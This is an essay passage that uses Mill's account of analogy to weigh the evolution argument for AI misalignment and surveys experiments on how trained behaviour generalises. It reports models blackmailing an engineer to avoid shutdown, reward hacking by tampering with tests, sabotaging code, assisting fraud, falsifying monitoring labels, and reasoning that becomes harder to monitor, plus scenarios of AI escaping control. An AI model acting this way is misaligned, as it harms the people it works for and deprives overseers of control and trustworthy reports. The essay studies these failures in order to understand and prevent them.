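Pope begins with animals that have no culture. Each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when the animals die, and only genetic changes remain. Humans began passing on some of what they learned, and learning is much faster than selection. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as selection. This figure treats one update in a brain as equal to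 one generation of selection. That is only a guess, but Pope thinks it probably undervalues the brain. Culture would still be much faster than selection if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

On this account, the leap happened because the results of billions of steps of learning had been lost under evolution, and progress sped up sharply once people found a way to keep some of them. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running a vast number of short-lived learners and deleting what each has learned after a single step of an outer process. Pope compares using evolution as a warning to learning about car safety from a company of "insane space clowns" whose cars exploded because they used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid such explosions by not using landmines.

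Pope's argument has the same form as Mill's about air and water on the moon, since AI training lacks the condition that produced the human leap. But Pope names two things that might replace that condition. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could gather their own training data and learn from it quickly. He expects either to produce a less abrupt change than culture did, and one that people can study as it happens.

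"No evidence" is still too strong, because we aren't certain that culture explains the whole human leap. Suppose that we start with a 20% chance of a sudden jump in AI, that an unexplained human leap would raise it to 40%, and that we are 80% sure of Pope's explanation. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 24%, so his explanation removes most of the support for a sudden jump but not all of it.

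Lo and Zhao's work makes Pope's explanation more plausible but weakens his reassurance. They compare selection alone with selection plus inherited learning, where individuals pass on improvements they acquired. They call this Lamarckian evolution, and it works much as culture does in Pope's account. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare, but the speed of inherited learning doesn't depend on how rare that behaviour is at first. A third kind of population, whose members also generate and test variants of themselves, adapts faster than both if its members learn well enough. Lo and Zhao note that some AI systems already do this, although Pope could say in 2023 that nobody built AI this way. Agents in a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, rewrite their own code and keep the changes that work.

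Whether control would survive such a jump is a separate question. Pope lists eight methods of making models behave well and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 combinations of method and advance to fail catastrophically. Mill would have called this reasoning from adjacent cases. It is good evidence about further advances of the same kind, but weaker evidence about advances that AI systems design themselves, because people designed all eleven.

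### What nobody knows about either case

Much of the source case is still unexplored. Biologists don't have a settled account of how human honesty, love and curiosity evolved, and they can't rerun evolution to see whether it would produce them again. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly wouldn't, even starting from something as complex as a jellyfish. They also note that most animals are unlike us in these respects. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. So humans are one of many outcomes selection might have had, and we don't know how typical they are.

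In the target case, the largest unknown is what goes on inside the models. Erden and Faltings describe what a trained network has learned as mostly incomprehensible, and say that lengthy analysis often yields only vague insights. A developer who sees a model behave well usually can't tell why from the weights. No one knows how developers will train AI systems ten years from now, or whether those systems will have stable aims.

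Another gap is harder to close, because the new situations that matter most are the hardest to include in training or testing. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that could escape human control. Nobody can safely put a system in that position to see what it does, and a clever one might detect a simulation. This difficulty is probably the best reason to take the evolution argument seriously, because people too acted on their old drives in new ways once they had the power to do so.

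By Mill's rule, the analogy with evolution shows that training can produce a system with the wrong aims, but gives only slight support to the claim that it probably will. The known resemblances and differences balance once they are grouped, most of what *m* might depend on is unexamined, and even the source case is open to dispute. The critics' comparisons with dogs and children aren't much stronger, since nobody knows how either would behave with far greater power than the people who raised them. People who hear all three comparisons will therefore keep their initial view of whether disaster is likely, much as Brewster and Whewell drew opposite conclusions from the same planets. Unlike Brewster and Whewell, who couldn't visit Jupiter, AI developers can run experiments in which they train a model twice with one thing changed and compare the results.

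## Moving from analogy to experiment

The last step in applying Mill's rule is to decide how to use the conclusion. In *Of Analogy*, the chapter that contains the rule, Mill allows two uses. If the target is an adjacent case, meaning one very similar to cases already observed, we may act on the conclusion for the time being. Any other analogy is only a "guide-post" towards an experiment. Mill thought analogies were most valuable to science in this second role, and that even the faintest could help if it gave someone a reason to try one experiment before another.

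### Adjacent cases

Mill considered effects that have always occurred when many conditions were present, but whose causes we know imperfectly or not at all. He thought such an effect could still be highly probable in a new case that lacked only one or a few of those conditions.

People rely on an adjacent case whenever they have a flu jab. Manufacturers change the strains in the vaccine most years, and regulators don't usually demand a new effectiveness trial each time, because nearly everything else about the vaccine stays the same. This has worked well for predicting side effects, but less well for predicting protection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the vaccine cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 60% in the winter of 2010–11. In 2014–15 the figure was only 19%, because the main circulating virus had changed after manufacturers chose the strains.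 A new vaccine can therefore be an adjacent case when *m* is a sore arm but not when *m* is protection.

One missing condition can matter more than all the shared ones, as when bread dough lacks yeast. Mill's wording obscures this because he measures closeness by how many conditions two cases share. Before we call a case adjacent, we need a reason to think *m* doesn't depend on whatever is missing. The best reason is usually that *m* has persisted through similar changes before.

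### Newton's diamond and Schaumann's mice

In a footnote to the chapter, Mill discusses Isaac Newton's guess that diamond would burn. Newton had compared how strongly various substances bend light with how dense they are. In his *Opticks* (1704) he squared each substance's refractive index, subtracted one and divided by the density. These are some of his results, rounded:

| Substance | Bending power for its density | Burns? |
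|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.46 | Not known to Newton |
| Amber | 1.37 | Yes |
| Olive oil | 1.26 | Yes |
| Rainwater | 0.78 | No |
| Common glass | 0.54 | No |

Diamond's refractive power relative to its density was close to that of oils and resins, so Newton suggested that it was probably an oily substance that had solidified. Water's was higher than that of glass and most salts, and Mill says that Newton inferred it had a combustible ingredient. Both guesses were right. Antoine Lavoisier and other chemists burned diamonds in the 1770s, and water contains hydrogen, which is combustible.

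Mill refused to treat this success as proof that Newton had foreseen a law of nature. He pointed out that nobody had found a real connection between bending light and burning. Later evidence from anatase, a mineral form of titanium dioxide, supports him. Anatase has a refractive index of about 2.55 and a density of about 3.9 grams per cubic centimetre, so it scores 1.41 on Newton's measure, more than amber. But it can't burn, because its titanium has already combined with all the oxygen it can take. Newton's reasoning would have failed if he had tested anatase instead of diamond, but it was still a good reason to test diamond with a burning glass.

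Schaumann's discovery of meperidine began in the same way. He had no special reason to test his compounds as painkillers until he saw the mice's tails curl. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 such compounds relieves pain, but one in ten of those that curl tails does. A tail-curling compound will still probably fail, but a chemist who tests only those compounds needs about ten tests to find a painkiller instead of about 100. An analogy can therefore justify a test even when its conclusion is probably false, depending on what the test costs and what a success would be worth.

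After testing meperidine on animals, researchers had to infer that it would work in people too. Such inferences are usually good enough to justify a careful trial, but they can fail badly. In 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six men were in intensive care within a day. Researchers later traced the difference to one type of immune cell, which carries the drug's target in people but not in those monkeys.

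### When the guide-post points the wrong way

Charles Darwin also used an analogy as a guide-post. In 1860 he told his former teacher John Henslow that the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether natural selection explained a large number of other facts. On this reading of his argument, the analogy gave Darwin a hypothesis and the other facts supplied most of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars reject this reading.

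A mistaken analogy can be useful in the same way. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms give out light much as tuning forks give out sound, so they looked for spectral lines whose frequencies were whole-number multiples of a lower frequency, like the overtones of a musical note. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney noticed that three of hydrogen's visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 to 27 to 32. But on the same scale a fourth line is at about 30.24, which isn't a whole number. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula that fitted all four lines and had nothing to do with overtones, and quantum theory later explained why it worked.

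Mill warned that people who mistake a hypothesis for an established truth will stop looking for other comparisons and trying the experiments those comparisons suggest. Someone who checked only Stoney's three lines, and not the fourth, would have thought the hypothesis was strongly confirmed.

### False analogy

Mill returned to analogy in Book V of the *System*, which is about fallacies. He thought people often overrate a fair analogy because they have too little imagination, rather than too much. Someone who can think of only one comparison will trust it, without noticing that other comparisons lead to different conclusions.

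Mill kept the name "false analogy" for a worse mistake, which is to infer one resemblance from another when the evidence indicates that the two are unconnected. His main example is the argument that a nation would do well under an absolute monarch because a family does well under a father who doesn't answer to his children. Mill replied that a father's rule works, when it does, because he loves his children and knows more than they do. A despot shares only the father's freedom from control, which isn't what makes the family do well.

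Mill also rejected the saying that nations grow old and die as animals do. An animal's decline comes from the same bodily changes that brought it to maturity. He saw no such process in nations, and thought they could die of disease or violence but not of old age.

Norton complains that warnings against false analogy are little help in advance, because we recognise a false analogy only when we already understand the subject. His example is the early nineteenth-century physicists who compared light with sound and water waves. Sound needs air and water waves need water, so they inferred that light also needs a medium, which they called the ether. A warning against weak analogies wouldn't have stopped them, because this one seemed strong.

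Mill's account is more useful than a general warning because we can apply it by finding out what *m* depends on in the source case and checking whether the resemblance includes it. Ordinary experience of families is enough to do this for the argument about kings. But Norton is right about the ether. Every wave that physicists understood had a medium, so they had no evidence that a wave could travel without one.

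### Was Mill too strict about light?

Mill did not accept the ether as established, because he did not accept the wave theory of light as what he called positive doctrine. He took the same view of its older rival, the emission theory, which held that light consists of particles. He thought neither theory could ever be tested by actual induction, but he valued both as sources of experiments. He conceded that if a hypothesis explains known facts and correctly predicts new ones, the laws of the thing it explains must at least be very similar to the laws of whatever it compares that thing to.

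The wave theory had passed some severe tests by the time Mill prepared his 1868 edition. Siméon Denis Poisson had worked out that if Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory was true, the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory required, whereas the emission theory required it to travel faster in water.

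Mill could answer that refuting one theory doesn't prove its rival, since there may be a third that nobody has thought of. He was right to be cautious about the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through it in 1887, and physicists gave it up after Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905.

But Mill was too strict about the waves themselves. By the 1860s physicists could calculate where the bright and dark bands in a beam would fall and then measure them, so they no longer had to argue from light's other resemblances to water. The calculations didn't depend on the ether, and physicists kept using them after they gave it up. Mill would have done better to judge the waves and the ether separately, asking what observers would have seen if each part of the theory were false. Arago would have seen no bright spot if light waves didn't interfere,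 but he would have seen it even if there were no ether.

Even so, the wave theory was incomplete, because light also delivers its energy in separate packets. Mill's concession that the laws of light and of waves must be very similar has held up better than his refusal to accept the wave theory or his contemporaries' confidence in it.

### Early experiments on AI training

The most direct way to find out whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations is to test a model in situations that were not in its training. When researchers also compare two copies whose training differed in only one respect, they are using Mill's Method of Difference.

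Early experiments of this kind used simple games. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the program still jumped skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level. Putting the coin somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

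In another 2022 experiment, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind studied a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed that partner too and kept losing points.

### When bad training spreads

Researchers later found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, summarises one such experiment under the title *Emergent Misalignment*. A team trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

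Reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task properly, can have a similar effect. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes tests might tamper with the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models which had learned to cheat in its own coding exercises also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside Anthropic's own training environments, and they published their code. They found some of the same misbehaviour, but a reader of their post pointed out in a comment that rates were low on every test but one and that the error bars were fairly wide. So there is some independent evidence for the effect, but its size is uncertain.

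Training may change how often a model cheats even if the model never practises cheating. In preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it could make a model cheat more or less often.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic's most detailed experiments on spreading good behaviour began with a failure in a fictional test. In the test, a model reads a company's emails, which show that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training prevent this.

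They mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training on text came before the blackmail test was published. They trained copies of Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

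| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

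About 10,000 examples of a model refusing in nearly the same situation as the tests achieved little, although Mill's rule would lead us to expect the most from the training that most resembled the tests. The advice examples were much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger of text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

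The quality of the answers seems to explain much of this. Claude drafted each answer in the advice examples and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A model trained on the advice examples also did better in a broader set of tests than models trained on the imitation dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

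In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further training by reinforcement learning.

Despite these successes, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training, the training meant to make models behave well, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey added, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many kinds of training, some of which did little. Models also still misbehave. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code,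 assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

### What remains of the evolution argument

The experiments show directly that an AI system can behave well in training and badly in new situations. This part of the argument from natural selection therefore no longer depends on the comparison with humans.

Moving a few coins changed what the game-playing program did, and three million tokens of advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour on three tests. These results weaken the suggestion that developers can do little about such behaviour.

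They also suggest that AI systems can go wrong for reasons that have no counterpart in evolution. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, either directly or while teaching other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations. In an unfamiliar kind of task, the model fell back on what it had learned in its initial training on text, which included science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Our taste for sugar arose differently, because selection favoured the taste itself.

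The results on reward hacking are closer to the evolution argument because the rewards did produce the unwanted trait. But the developers had accidentally rewarded cheating, much as the breeders who counted eggs had rewarded bullying hens. In the evolution argument, unwanted traits arise even when the process rewards exactly what it is supposed to.

None of these experiments shows whether a very capable system would form lasting aims of its own and pursue them against people's wishes. Researchers measured what the models did and said, and a model whose only aim was to look good might have passed the same tests. They also did not test whether a system would keep its aims after thinking about them for a long time.

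### From today's models to more capable ones

Anyone who uses these results to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems is arguing from analogy again. Today's models are now the source case, future systems are the target, and *m* might be that training on ethical reasoning prevents blackmail.

A company's next model is often an adjacent case, because it has a similar design and learns from similar data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far some methods carry over. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed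 those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence about somewhat larger models and kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their own methods work at different scales.

Developers could try to reach a distant case through a series of adjacent ones. Suppose a method that works on one generation of models has a 95% chance of working on the next. If nobody checks it again, the chance that it works through ten generations is about 60%. If developers test the method at every generation and repair whatever fails, they never have to rely on it for more than one step without a new test.

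This works only while developers can detect a failure and survive it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI system really could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". A system might behave well in every earlier test because misbehaving would have gained it nothing, which would no longer be true on the first dangerous input. That input might differ from the last safe test in only one respect, as the volunteers in London differed from the monkeys in one type of immune cell, and still not be an adjacent case for this *m*.

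Developers may also find it harder to tell what more capable models are doing. Today they can learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Mill's unexplored region would then grow while the target became less like the source. Lindsey's team is trying to prevent this by directly examining the activity inside models.

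Mill's remarks on classification raise a further doubt. He held that some classes, which he called Kinds, differ from one another in endless ways that nobody has yet discovered. We can learn about a Kind only by studying its own members, and an inference from anything outside it is usually a weak analogy. A large salt crystal belongs to the same Kind as a small one, but a buttercup and a mushroom belong to different Kinds. Nobody knows whether a system far more capable than people would differ only in scale, as the larger crystal does, or would belong to a different Kind.

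In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if future systems don't closely resemble present ones. Developers can look for early evidence of whether an alignment method will keep working by applying it to models of increasing size. If it works less well on each larger model, they have reason to expect it to fail on the next. If it works equally well on all of them, they have better reason to trust it on a slightly larger model, but still little evidence that it would work on one that could escape their control.
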